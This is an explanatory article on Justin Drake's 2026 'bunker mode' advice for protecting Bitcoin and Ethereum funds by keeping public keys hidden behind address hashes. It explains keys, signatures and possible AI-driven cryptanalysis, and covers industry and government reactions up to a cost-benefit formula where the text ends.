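# Justin Drake's "bunker mode": protecting crypto funds by keeping public keys hidden

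## Keys, addresses and the moment a public key becomes visible

In bunker mode, a cryptocurrency owner keeps funds only at addresses whose public keys nobody else has seen, and moves whatever is left to a new address after every payment. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it on 7 October 2026. He feared that AI-driven mathematics could break the signatures protecting Bitcoin and Ethereum before quantum computers do. His post recommended moving assets to "addresses whose pubkeys remain hidden behind a hash", as Torpey (2026) reported the next day in *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'*. To judge that advice, readers need to know what a public key is, how it differs from an address, and when other people can see it.

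Bitcoin and Ethereum are blockchains, public ledgers copied across thousands of computers that record how much each address holds. The coins exist only as entries in these ledgers, and anyone who can produce the right signature for an address can spend what is recorded there. A wallet is a program or device that stores private keys, the secret numbers used to make these signatures. In self-custody, only the holder controls the keys. The SEC's *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a staff bulletin from the US securities regulator, calls the alternative third-party custody, in which an exchange or another firm controls the keys and decides which addresses hold the coins. Many wallets also issue a seed phrase, a list of random words from which the software can rebuild the private keys if the device breaks. FINRA's *Storing Crypto Assets*, a guide from the US brokerage industry's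 self-regulator, describes the seed phrase as an emergency backup.

### From a random number to an address

A private key is a number picked at random between 1 and a limit slightly below 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.158 × 10⁷⁷. O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Keys, Addresses* describes making one by tossing a coin 256 times and writing down the results as ones and zeros. This needs no internet connection or permission, and the network has no record that the key exists. The range is so large that a thief will never guess the right number, provided it was chosen at random. O'Reilly's companion chapter on Ethereum, *Chapter 4. Cryptography*, warns that a number made up by a person or supplied by a poor random-number generator is much easier to guess.

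From the private key the wallet computes the public key. Bitcoin and Ethereum both use the same elliptic curve for this, secp256k1, which consists of the pairs of whole numbers (x, y) that satisfy

y² = x³ + 7 (mod p), where p = 2²⁵⁶ − 2³² − 977.

"Mod p" means that only the remainder after division by p counts. Points on the curve have an addition rule of their own. Draw a line through two points, find the third place where it meets the curve, and reflect that place in the horizontal axis: the result is their sum. To add a point to itself, use the tangent instead. Everyone starts from the same published point, G, and the public key K for a private key k is

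K = k × G,

that is, G added to itself k times.

The wallet can't carry out 10⁷⁷ additions one after another, so it uses repeated doubling. Doubling G gives 2G, doubling that gives 4G, then 8G, and after about 256 doublings the wallet has all the points it needs to add up to kG for any k. A phone does this in well under a second. In a toy version with p = 17 and G = (1, 5), doubling G gives (2, 10) and doubling again gives (12, 1), so the private key 4 has the public key (12, 1).

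Going backwards from (12, 1) to 4 is easy on the toy curve, because it has only 17 dots and anyone can list the multiples of G until (12, 1) turns up. On secp256k1 the list has about 10⁷⁷ entries. Finding k from K is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and the whole system is safe only if this problem is hard. The best published methods for ordinary computers need roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, which is far beyond all the computers in the world put together. O'Reilly overstates the difficulty by putting it on a par with trying every possible key, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ steps.

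Nobody has proved that the problem must be hard, however. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026), a Google Quantum AI paper that Drake co-wrote, describes its hardness as an assumption at the heart of most cryptocurrency security. Shor's algorithm, a procedure for quantum computers, would solve the problem on a large enough machine, though nobody has publicly shown such a machine. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm, so it is unclear from the announcement whether secp256k1 is affected. Calling the step from public key back to private key "infeasible" therefore means that it is infeasible by any published method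 on any machine known to exist.

In many cases one more step turns the public key into an address. The wallet runs the key through a hash function, which reduces data of any length to a short fingerprint. The same key always gives the same fingerprint, and the slightest change in the key gives a completely different one. Bitcoin's classic addresses apply two such functions in a row, SHA-256 and then RIPEMD-160, and end up with 160 bits, or 20 bytes. Ethereum applies a function called Keccak-256 and keeps the last 20 bytes, according to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the project's own documentation. (Some Bitcoin address formats skip the hash and carry a public key openly.)

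The O'Reilly chapter gives an example in which the private key begins 1E99423A, the first coordinate of the public key begins F028892B, and the address is 1J7mdg5rbQyUHENYdx39WVWK7fsLpEoXZy. The chapter prints the private key in full, so any reader could spend coins sent to that address.

The hash is also easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, though for a different reason. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that no published method recovers a public key from an address much faster than trying one key after another until a fingerprint matches, and there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible fingerprints. Quantum computers threaten the hash less than the curve, because Shor's algorithm does not apply to hashes, and Babbush and colleagues do not regard Grover's algorithm, which does apply, as a credible threat.

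Getting from an address back to a public key and from a public key back to a private key are separate mathematical problems. Someone who found a fast way to solve the discrete logarithm problem on secp256k1 could compute the private key from any public key, but would first need the public key, which an address made by hashing does not reveal. Drake's advice depends on this separation. It also assumes that the hash functions remain secure, and a discovery about elliptic curves would give no particular reason to doubt that.

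Popular explanations tend to confuse public keys with addresses. The SEC bulletin compares the public key to an e-mail address, and FINRA writes of people sending transactions "to your public key". The confusion is harmless for someone who only wants to receive a payment, but it is badly misleading for bunker mode, because a holder can publish an address and still keep the public key behind it secret.

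### What a signature proves, and what it gives away

The public key normally stays hidden only until the first payment out. To spend, the wallet uses the private key to sign the transaction details. Ethereum accounts and most Bitcoin addresses use a signature scheme called the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). The signature proves that someone who knew the private key approved this exact transaction, without disclosing the key. If a third party changes the amount or the recipient, the signature is no longer valid.

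The computers that check the signature share no secret with the holder, so they check it against the public key. Rosenberg explains in *P2PKH*, a lecture for a University of Miami course on blockchains, that a public key can verify only numbers that the matching private key produced. The address cannot replace the public key because the check requires arithmetic with the point K. A hash is not a point on the curve, and hashing destroys the structure that the arithmetic needs.

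A Bitcoin holder who spends from a hashed address therefore has to include both the signature and the full public key in the transaction. The computers checking it first hash the public key and compare the result with the address on the ledger to confirm that it is the right key. Then they use the key to test the signature. Ethereum transactions do not include the public key separately, but anyone can compute it from the signature, so sending one also reveals the key.

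Blockchains keep their history, and anybody may download it. Once a public key is in a block, there is no taking it back.

The key becomes visible as soon as the wallet broadcasts the transaction, while it is still unconfirmed (not yet included in a block). On Bitcoin, unconfirmed transactions normally wait in a public queue called the mempool, where anyone running the right software can read them, including their keys. A new Bitcoin block arrives every ten minutes on average, and an Ethereum block about every 12 seconds, although Babbush and colleagues note that a Bitcoin transaction can wait for days when traffic is heavy. Even if the holder manages to replace or cancel the payment, the key remains exposed because other computers have already received it.

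The risk from a visible public key depends on how quickly a thief can find the matching private key. Babbush and colleagues distinguish an on-spend attack, in which the thief must find the private key during the short wait before a payment is final, from an at-rest attack, in which the public key is already visible and the thief can take days or longer. Drake had in mind a break that takes about a week. That would be much too slow to intercept an ordinary Bitcoin payment before it enters a block, but fast enough to empty an address that somebody used once in 2019 and has kept savings at ever since.

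### Two holders

Suppose Maya and Tom each have a Bitcoin address made by hashing, and each address has received two payments of one bitcoin. Tom has spent one of his payments, and Maya has never spent anything. An observer looks up both addresses in a block explorer, a website that shows the ledger in readable form and lists the payments in and out of any address.

| What the observer can read | Maya, who has only received | Tom, who has also spent |
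|---|---|---|
| The address, a hash of the public key | Yes | Yes |
| The size and date of each payment | Yes | Yes |
| The public key | No | Yes, permanently |
| A signature made with the private key | No | Yes |
| The private key or the seed phrase | No | No |
| What keeps a thief from the coins still there | The hash and the curve | The curve alone |

The observer knows that Maya's address holds two bitcoins and Tom's holds one, and can keep watching both balances.

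After a break, a thief could copy Tom's public key from his old transaction, compute the private key, and sign a payment of his remaining bitcoin to the thief's own address. The network would accept the payment because the signature would be as valid as one of Tom's. The thief could not do the same to Maya without first having her public key. Babbush and colleagues likewise conclude that a quantum attacker cannot begin an at-rest attack if there is no past spend and no other public record of the key. The second condition matters as much as the first, because Maya's key could have reached other people by a route that her address's history in a block explorer does not show. She would then be as exposed as Tom without knowing it.

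No published method lets a thief use Tom's public key to steal his funds today, and millions of people have relied on that for years. But Tom has lost the second barrier, because anyone can now save his public key for free and keep it in case someone finds a way to use it.

Maya can receive any number of payments at her address without revealing her public key. Her first payment from that address will reveal it, and any coins that remain there or arrive later will then have only the same protection as Tom's.

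Tom cannot return to Maya's position, because his public key will stay on the ledger for good. According to the SEC bulletin, a private key cannot be changed once it exists, so he cannot replace it the way he would reset a password and keep the account. He can only send the remaining bitcoin to a new address, one whose key has never signed anything and whose public key nobody else has seen, so that nothing is left to steal at the old one.

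## What Drake proposed on 7 October 2026

A single holder can enter bunker mode just by transferring funds to a new address, as Tom did. Drake wanted the whole industry to do the same, although nobody had shown a practical attack, and he addressed the largest holders first, as Daodu reported in *Can Quantum Computers Break Bitcoin?* (2026). His post on X drew millions of views, according to Wise in *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake* (2026). He was responding to 722 mathematical results from an internal AI model, which OpenAI had published the day before.

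### The rules

The fullest account of the post comes from 채 (2026), in *비트코인·이더리움 서명, 양자컴퓨터보다 AI가 먼저 뚫을 수도…드레이크 ‘벙커 모드’ 촉구*, a report for the South Korean news site Wikitree. Drake's requests come down to five rules:

1. Start planning, calmly. Drake asked the industry to begin planning that day, which is much less than asking anyone to move money that day.
2. Carry out a controlled mass migration to fresh addresses, whose public keys are still hidden.
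3. Let large holders go first, and let them move most of their funds.
4. After signing any transaction, move whatever remains to another fresh address. It may come from the same seed phrase.
5. Do not rush. Drake thought a hasty migration would do more harm than good.

Drake's calls for calm make sense even though he warned that the danger might be months away, because a transfer to a mistyped address loses the money immediately and permanently, whereas the break he feared might never come. He also stressed that the move is a simple precaution that needs no new cryptography or wallet. A holder who has planned the move can therefore make it fairly quickly and has little reason to panic.

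Drake relies on the hash because he thinks elliptic curves are more likely to fail than hash functions. Elliptic curves have a rich mathematical structure that a mathematician or an AI model might exploit. Hash functions are deliberately designed to have as little of that structure as possible.

Rule 4 takes the most effort because a holder has to keep following it. Suppose an investment fund has 1,000 bitcoins at an old address whose public key has been exposed by years of payments. The fund moves them all to a fresh address, B, whose public key is still hidden. Six months later it pays a supplier 10 bitcoins from B. The signature exposes B's public key, so the fund sends the other 990 bitcoins (less the network fee) to a second fresh address, C. It must then stop using B, even for deposits. If the fund pays one bill a month, it will retire twelve addresses a year.

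This is tolerable for savings but impractical for a business such as an exchange, which processes customer withdrawals all day. Wise compares Drake's addresses to deep cold storage, from which the owner moves nothing except in an emergency, and adds that the sweep should ideally enter the same block as the payment. Drake asks for *most* of the funds to be moved, not all, so an exchange could keep a small working balance at addresses it uses constantly and accept the risk on that part.

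Holders can reuse a seed phrase, as the proposal permits, without exposing the public key of a new address. Wallet software can compute a long series of private keys from one seed phrase, each with its own public key and address, and signing with one private key reveals only the matching public key. The holder can therefore use the next unused address in the wallet and keep the same written backup, which avoids the risk of making and storing a new one. This assumes that the unused public keys have not leaked another way, such as through an extended public key, a code from which software can compute many of a wallet's public keys.

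### A week on a GPU cluster

Drake used "break" to mean recovering a private key from its public key in about a week, using existing hardware that someone could buy, such as a large cluster of GPUs. GPUs are the chips that AI companies buy by the tens of thousands to train their models. A thief would need a mathematical shortcut that nobody has published, but not a quantum computer.

The week matters a lot for rule 4. In seven days Bitcoin adds about 1,000 blocks to its ledger and Ethereum about 50,000. If the fund in the example sweeps its 990 bitcoins in the same block as the payment, or even the next morning, a thief who starts work on B's public key will finish days later and find an empty address. A careless holder who sweeps after three days also keeps the coins.

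A faster break would shrink that margin. A cluster ten times as large would need about 17 hours, if the work divides evenly among the chips, and an improved method might need less. If the time fell to a few minutes, a thief could target payments still waiting to enter a block, and sweeping afterwards would come too late. Bunker mode therefore works well against the kind of break Drake defines. His definition is a reasonable guess at what a first attack might look like, since first attacks tend to be slow and expensive, but there is no reason to expect a method that takes a week at first to stay that slow.

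Cryptographers often use "break" more loosely, for any method that beats the strength a scheme is supposed to have. The difference became important in December, when Drake returned to the subject. Basis Desk's *Drake Warns of AI Threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum Curves* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the crypto news site Unchained, says Drake estimated that secp256k1's strength might fall from 128 bits to about 85. Each bit doubles the work, so an attack would take around nine trillion times fewer steps. Drake called such figures "speculative best guesses" and conceded that the running time was undisclosed. A day earlier, EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* had described the reported result as not practical today. If both accounts are right, the curve has lost much of its safety margin, but nobody has yet achieved a break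 in the sense Drake used in October.

### "Months not years"

*Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026) quotes Drake telling holders to "brace for the possibility" of a break "in the worst case in months not years". 채 likewise reports that Drake thought it reasonable to prepare for ECDSA failing before Q-Day, the day a quantum computer can recover private keys from public keys, and that he did not claim anyone had already broken it. Wise goes well beyond Drake's words by turning the warning into a prediction that AI "will" break elliptic-curve cryptography within months and by writing that Drake regards the breakthrough as essentially inevitable.

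The difference affects how a holder should read the advice. Someone who expects a break by spring should move everything now and accept a few mistakes, while someone who merely can't rule it out should roughly follow Drake's advice to plan and move in good order. The weakness of a worst case is that it is very hard to test. If 2027 passes without a break, neither Drake nor his critics will have been wrong.

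Neither blockchain could replace its signatures within months. Drake has been aiming to make Ethereum fully resistant to quantum computers by 2029, a schedule he set with Q-Day in mind. He favors hiding public keys as a stopgap because holders can do it with their existing software, while new signatures are still years away. Drake wrote that leaving bunker mode safely "will require post-AI cryptography".

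### The firms that should lead

Drake named five companies that could set an example by strengthening their cold storage, which keeps private keys on offline devices. They were the exchanges Binance and Bitfinex, the US brokerage Robinhood, the crypto firm Bitbank, and Tether, which issues the most widely used dollar-linked token. He also pointed readers to a risk list from Project Eleven, a company that tracks exposed public keys on Bitcoin.

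Even a well-run custodian's cold storage may need strengthening, because it protects the private key from hackers but doesn't hide the public key. A firm can keep a private key on an offline device in a guarded vault for ten years and still have published the matching public key the first time it paid out a withdrawal. If the break Drake describes happened, a thief could compute the private key from the public key on the ledger without going near the vault.

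It makes sense to start with such firms because their customers cannot enter bunker mode on their own, so a single decision at Binance covers more people than advice to individuals would. Large custodians also have staff whose job is to move large sums and who can rehearse a transfer before making it. Their reserve addresses, which can hold thousands of bitcoins behind one exposed key, are also among the most attractive targets for a thief.

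By 3 December Drake's advice had become more specific and was aimed at fewer people. According to Basis Desk, he said that custodians should complete the migration over 8 to 12 weeks and use a new address after each spend, that Binance should move the funds at two exposed Bitcoin addresses "ASAP", and that individuals with less than $10 million need not act. In October he had placed small holders later in the queue rather than exempting them.

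On the same day, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the US exchange Coinbase, published a staff memo declaring an internal "Code Red" (Roberts, 2026, *Coinbase CEO declares Code Red*). The memo followed a warning from the US National Security Agency and other government bodies, and a joint statement by Anthropic, Google and other technology companies in response. Armstrong was speeding up work on "post-quantum protections", the long-term repair, rather than putting the exchange into bunker mode. Moving reserves behind hidden keys is a separate job that a custodian can do in the meantime.

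The replies from the industry in October were mixed. Meltem Demirors, a general partner at the investment firm Crucible, thanked Drake for a measured announcement and asked what it meant for hardware wallets such as Ledger's, and for custody arrangements that require signatures from several keys. The rules apply unchanged to hardware wallets because, like a custodian's vault, they protect only the private key. Arrangements with several keys are more complicated because one payment can expose more than one public key.

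### Satoshi's shield

Drake also offered small holders some reassurance. He expected a thief to go first after about 20,000 early Bitcoin addresses that hold 50 bitcoins each and have exposed public keys. These addresses are widely thought to belong to Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, and Drake called them "Satoshi's shield".

Drake's own definition of a break gives this some support. If each private key takes a week to crack, one cluster would need more than 380 years to work through all 20,000 addresses. Those addresses hold a million bitcoins, worth about $56 billion at the price of 3 December, so a thief would have little reason to target someone with half a bitcoin.

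Satoshi's coins, however, are split among 20,000 addresses, and a week's work on one address yields only 50 bitcoins, or about $2.8 million. Suppose the thief rents 10,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each (both figures are illustrative). The week costs $3.4 million, so he loses money on every one of Satoshi's addresses. He would ignore them and attack the large exchange reserves, where the same week might yield thousands of bitcoins. In this case, the cost of the attack protects small holders, and it would protect them just as well without Satoshi's coins. That protection weakens as the attack gets cheaper.

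Satoshi's coins don't shield anyone with more than 50 bitcoins behind a single exposed key. This fits badly with the $10 million threshold that Drake gave in December. At that day's price, $10 million was about 178 bitcoins, so under Drake's advice a person with 100 bitcoins at one old, reused address had no need to act, even though that address would be worth twice as much to a thief as any of Satoshi's. The advice makes more sense for somebody whose coins are spread over many addresses. A holder near the threshold would do better to look at the largest balance behind any one exposed key than at the total.

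Satoshi's coins also can't protect everyone else whose coins are exposed. Stone cites an estimate by the analytics firm Glassnode that about 6.26 million bitcoins, 31% of the supply, sit at addresses whose public keys are already visible. Satoshi's million is about a sixth of that.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, in a podcast quoted by Stone, imagines a thief who empties "Satoshi's wallet", bets on a fall in the price, and then announces the theft. This kind of thief fits Drake's argument well. He needs only one of the 20,000 addresses, since the news alone would sink the price, and the bet could pay for the GPUs many times over. But a thief who hopes to keep stealing for a year would avoid the most closely watched coins in the world. He would prefer addresses whose owners are dead or inattentive, or firms whose losses would look like an ordinary hack. Nobody knows which kind would come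 first, and several thieves could easily be active at once.

Even perfect protection would secure only a small holder's coins, not their value. Palihapitiya thinks that Bitcoin will eventually suffer a hack and then go "to zero". Even if he is wrong about that, a proven theft of Satoshi's coins would hurt everyone who owns bitcoin. Holders with exposed keys would at least be alerted by the theft and might still have time to move their coins, but they would be doing so alongside many others and in the kind of hurry that Drake warned against.

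채 notes that Bitcoin.com News added to its own report that the shield does not guarantee the safety of small wallets. That warning is correct but probably too mild, because the shield is only a guess about the order in which thieves would choose their victims. Small holders whose public keys are hidden don't need it, and those whose keys are exposed can get better protection by making one careful transfer.

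### How much of this is new

Wise complains that Drake presented a well-known habit as new. Careful Bitcoin users have long avoided reusing addresses, and Satoshi recommended a new key pair for every transaction in October 2008, before the network existed. BitGo, which holds crypto for institutions, replied to Drake that it had been offering "bunker mode" since 2013.

The complaint is fair about the technique, and Drake hardly disputed it, since he presented the lack of new technology as an advantage. But he recommended it for a different reason than Satoshi, who wanted new keys for transactions "to keep them from being linked to a common owner". An occasional lapse reduces privacy only a little, whereas after a cryptographic break, one lapse can lose everything that remains at the address. Drake also asked for a planned migration by the firms that hold other people's coins, which individuals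 can't bring about through their own habits. BitGo's one-line reply on X shows that at least one custodian thinks its customers already have this, but it is not evidence of how many of BitGo's public keys are hidden.

Satoshi's own coins best illustrate the difference between the old advice and the new. If the 20,000 addresses are his, he followed his rule and used a new key pair for each reward of 50 bitcoins. He has never spent those coins, so no signature has revealed their public keys. The coins are still exposed because the payments that created them recorded the full public key on the ledger instead of a hash.

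## Whether the danger justifies moving funds now

The best short argument against hurrying is that Satoshi's coins have sat behind readable public keys since Bitcoin's early days and nobody has stolen them. At the price of 5 December, the 6.26 million bitcoins in Glassnode's estimate were worth about $270 billion. Anyone who could turn a public key into a private one would have a strong reason to steal them, but no thief has visibly done so.

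Drake thinks this record is a poor guide to the next few years. He believes that AI is overturning beliefs mathematicians have held for decades, that elliptic curves are more likely to be broken than hash functions, and that whoever finds a break may keep it secret. These claims are plausible, but they justify very different actions for an exchange and for someone with half a bitcoin.

### From theorems to signatures

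Drake's inference from OpenAI's 722 results works even if none of them concerns cryptography. No one has proved that the discrete logarithm problem is hard. Cryptographers believe it is because able people have looked for a shortcut for decades and failed, and mathematicians believed many of their conjectures for the same reason. If an AI model can settle questions that defeated able people for that long, decades of failure are weaker evidence than they used to be.

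Lucien Bourdon of Trezor, a hardware wallet maker, noted in reply that no published advance affects ECDSA. That was still true two months later, when *비트코인 secp256k1 곡선, 펜 플롯 작품으로 재탄생…출처 불분명 상수 없는 곡선* (채, 2026), an article about a pen drawing of Bitcoin's curve, reported a Bitcoin security consortium's view that no public attack exists.

The 722 results also don't show how likely the model is to solve the next problem, because they leave out the problems it failed to solve. Some long-held conjectures were false, and a single counterexample was enough to refute them. But if the discrete logarithm problem on secp256k1 is as hard as people think, there is no shortcut for even a more capable model to find. Nobody knows whether it is that hard. The October results are a reason to trust the curve somewhat less, but they don't come close to showing that it will fail.

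### Why curves might fail before hashes

Anyone can add and double points on secp256k1 and rearrange the sums, and the results follow exact rules. Signatures depend on those rules, but an attacker might exploit them too. In the 1990s, mathematicians found fast attacks on a few special families of elliptic curves, which designers have avoided ever since. Mathematicians have published no comparable attack on curves like secp256k1, although elliptic-curve cryptography dates from 1985.

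Researchers have broken two hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, by producing pairs of different files with the same fingerprint. Those attacks don't undermine Drake's premise, because a thief facing a hidden key would have to work backwards from a given fingerprint. Nobody has published a practical way to do that, even for MD5, which is more than thirty years old.

By December, Drake was applying the same reasoning well beyond elliptic curves. According to EconoTimes, he considers all algebraic cryptography particularly vulnerable to AI, including schemes built on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. He put RSA, an older scheme based on multiplying large primes, first on his list of major targets, followed by elliptic curves.

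His warning, reported on 2 December, followed an account of research by Anthropic that described a theoretical drop, from exponential to quasi-polynomial, in the number of steps needed to attack one group of lattice schemes. For a problem of size n = 1,000, a typical exponential attack takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰¹, while a typical quasi-polynomial attack takes n raised to the power log₂ n, or about 10³⁰. These are textbook formulas, not figures for the schemes in question, where large fixed multipliers make the attack impractical. Drake replied that cryptanalysts have tended to reduce such multipliers. He also thought that earlier publication might have changed which schemes survived the selection of new US standards.

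The lattice result is decent evidence for his view of structure, because the schemes concerned use *structured* lattices, to which designers added algebraic regularity to keep the keys small. The result is not evidence about ECDSA, which doesn't use lattices. EconoTimes' phrase "not practical today" describes the lattice attack, so it should not reassure anyone about secp256k1.

### What silence is worth

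Yehuda Lindell, a cryptographer at Coinbase, saw "no evidence whatsoever" that ECDSA had weakened. Drake could agree and still give the same advice, because anyone who found a way to break ECDSA might keep it secret. A thief would rather exploit it, and a responsible company would want repairs under way before disclosing it.

This sort of argument is frustrating because a lack of news can't count against it. Still, a criminal who could compute private keys would probably have emptied a large exposed address by now, so the fact that these addresses are untouched suggests that no criminal can. This is much weaker evidence about whether an AI company or most governments can, since they would have better uses for the method than stealing bitcoins.

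Events since October have strengthened Drake's case. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had found the weaknesses "in recent months". The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to them and consulted officials on what to make public and when. They are withholding the exact discovery dates, so one of them may already have had its result in October, when Lindell and Bourdon were correctly describing the public evidence.

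In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, Cook (2026) passes on a more extreme suspicion, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has known for a decade of an attack on elliptic curves. The agency has for years recommended a larger curve, P-384, but ordinary caution would explain that advice just as well.

Drake has suggested that such a silence could end with a serious disclosure that shows a break is possible but withholds the method. He estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail unreleased frontier systems by about nine months. He thinks this gap could give networks time to migrate before the method spreads.

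If a lab announced a break of ECDSA now, freely available models might rediscover it by around September 2027. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for Ethereum's AI-resistant upgrades, and 2027 to 2028 as Drake's window of risk for attacks run on ordinary computers. The upgrades could easily come too late, and holders would then need bunker mode as a stopgap.

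### Sobriety and "doomerism"

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, was more pessimistic than Drake and thought that public-key cryptography might be lost. Even then, cryptocurrency owners would be better placed than most people, because programmers can build signatures from hash functions alone but know of no comparable way for strangers to exchange secret messages.

Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, took the risk seriously but told nobody to scramble, which is roughly what Drake had asked for.

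Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, first called the warning sober, but within two days, by 9 October, he was rejecting its "doomerism". Doomers expect disaster, so the word fits some of the coverage better than it fits Drake, who described a worst case and asked people to stay calm. The name "bunker mode" does invite the charge, though. A person can also reject the gloom and still agree that an exchange should not keep thousands of bitcoins behind one exposed key.

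None of these people claimed to know of a working attack. They disagreed about how much a holder should do to guard against a possible one, and studying the October results more closely could not have settled that.

### What the agencies and the AI companies confirmed

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, as quoted in EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two messages, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws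 Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

They are less contradictory than they look. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the key passage of the NSA notice, which attributes the "significant threat" to the new discoveries *alongside* existing concerns about quantum computing. Part of the urgency also predates the discoveries. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the notice came a month before a 1 January deadline in the NSA's own transition program. It also reports that officials said there was no immediate threat, while researchers expected the attacks to improve.

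The NSA also warns in its notice that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Nobody can protect a message once a spy has recorded it, so every month of delay does permanent damage. A coin holder, however, loses nothing by emptying the address even one day before a thief finds the private key. A government warning about secrets therefore overstates the urgency for savings, provided that the holder does move in time.

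A day later, British cybersecurity officials confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in current use. They too saw "no immediate threat", according to a report by The Register that Tsai quotes. By 3 December, two governments had confirmed the discovery, and neither had mentioned ECDSA.

The statement of 5 December added that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so they are not programming errors that a software update could fix. Anthropic and OpenAI also said that the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers, so the result Drake discussed on 2 December is separate from the discoveries behind the government's warning. Both companies are moving the migration of their own systems forward from several years out to the first half of 2027. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents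 no 'immediate threat'* (2026) takes the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent. The companies' timetable partly supports that reading, because they would not give themselves until June if they expected thieves to have the method by January.

### Do the weaknesses affect Bitcoin's curve?

The joint statement leaves open which schemes have the weaknesses, as The Rupture Brief points out. The companies say that the post-quantum standards escape them because they rest on different mathematics. Those standards are meant to replace older public-key schemes, mainly RSA and schemes based on discrete logarithms. ECDSA is in the second group, which makes it one of a small number of candidates.

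Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai quotes, infers from the NSA notice that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", while RSA and P-384 might serve as a stopgap. He also infers that the attack needs no quantum computer, since the notice announces no advance in building one. He names P-256 and Curve25519, which protect websites and messages, but not secp256k1. A method that worked on 256-bit curves in general would also work on secp256k1, which is the same size.

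Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had more information, because officials or companies had briefed him on "something". He told readers to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. That is the most direct public hint from someone with inside knowledge, though Prince phrased it as a precaution and it covers nearly all older public-key cryptography.

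Google's plans support the same conclusion. 채 reports that in March 2027 its Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. Google is unlikely to force such a change on the web within months without a reason. But P-256 and secp256k1 use different constants, and the change is not evidence of an attack on either.

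Cook, a mathematical consultant, heard rumors first that "encryption is broken", then that both RSA and elliptic curves were, and finally that a new algorithm reduces the security of 256-bit curves from 128 bits to about 85 and does not affect RSA. Cook finds the last version the most believable, and its figure matches the one Drake gave in early December. Eli Ben-Sasson, chief executive of the blockchain company StarkWare, repeated essentially the same estimate in EconoTimes' *StarkWare CEO Warns Potential Algorithm Could Threaten 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Systems* (2026). Agreement among these three well-informed people is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because they may all be repeating one source and no algorithm is public.

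Suppose the rumor is true. Drake offered a scale to judge it by in his remarks to EconoTimes:

| Strength of the curve | Who could attack it, by Drake's estimate |
|---|---|
| 128 bits (the accepted figure) | Nobody |
| 100 bits | Still beyond a nation-state |
| 80 bits | Possibly a nation-state |
| 60 bits | The owner of a large GPU cluster |

An attack at 85 bits takes 32 times as much work as one at 80 bits and about 34 million times as much as one at 60. If a GPU cluster needed a week for the 60-bit attack, which would match Drake's October definition of a break, it would need about 640,000 years at 85 bits.

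Cook's estimate is far lower. He guesses that the energy for an 85-bit attack might cost around $100 million, with a range of $10 million to $1 billion depending partly on how specialised the hardware is. The two calculations differ so much because a GPU is a general-purpose chip and Cook's attacker may own something much more efficient. Outsiders can't price this attack with any confidence, but Cook's range matters for the largest targets. At $43,300 a bitcoin, $100 million is about 2,300 bitcoins, and some exchange reserves hold more than that behind a single key.

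### A falling price and some very old coins

Bitcoin fell 23%, from about $56,000 on 3 December to about $43,300 on 5 December. On the day of the joint statement it rose briefly to almost $44,700 but lost that gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief. Traders knew no more about the discoveries than anyone else. Some may have worried that the curve was insecure, and others may only have expected everyone else to sell, so the fall reflects alarm and isn't evidence about whether ECDSA is secure.

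The movement of some very old coins looked more sinister. CoinDesk, quoted by Tsai, reported that four wallets inactive since Bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer types of address on 3 December, hours after the US warning. EconoTimes' *Separate Transfers Involve 3,400 Bitcoin From Early Block Rewards* (2026) reports that 3,400 bitcoins from mining rewards paid between 4 December 2009 and 24 June 2010 arrived at 68 newly created addresses on 3 and 4 December.

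The ledger alone can't rule out a thief with a secret method, because a thief using a stolen private key produces the same signatures as the owner. But the pattern makes theft unlikely. At a week per key, one cluster would have needed about sixteen months for 68 keys, and the thief would have passed over richer addresses. The new addresses received an average of 50 bitcoins each, the size of a single mining reward in those years, which suggests an owner keeping the old lots separate. An early miner who read the news and moved the coins, whether to sell them or to keep them safe, would explain all of this without any break in the cryptography, and an owner following Drake's advice would leave the same pattern.

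### Who should move now

Waiting costs nothing if the break never comes, and moving carries a fee and a small risk of a costly mistake. A holder can compare the two roughly. Let V be the value at the address, f the fee, r the chance of losing the coins through an error during the move, and p the chance that a thief takes them if they stay. Moving is worthwhile when

p × V > r × V + f.

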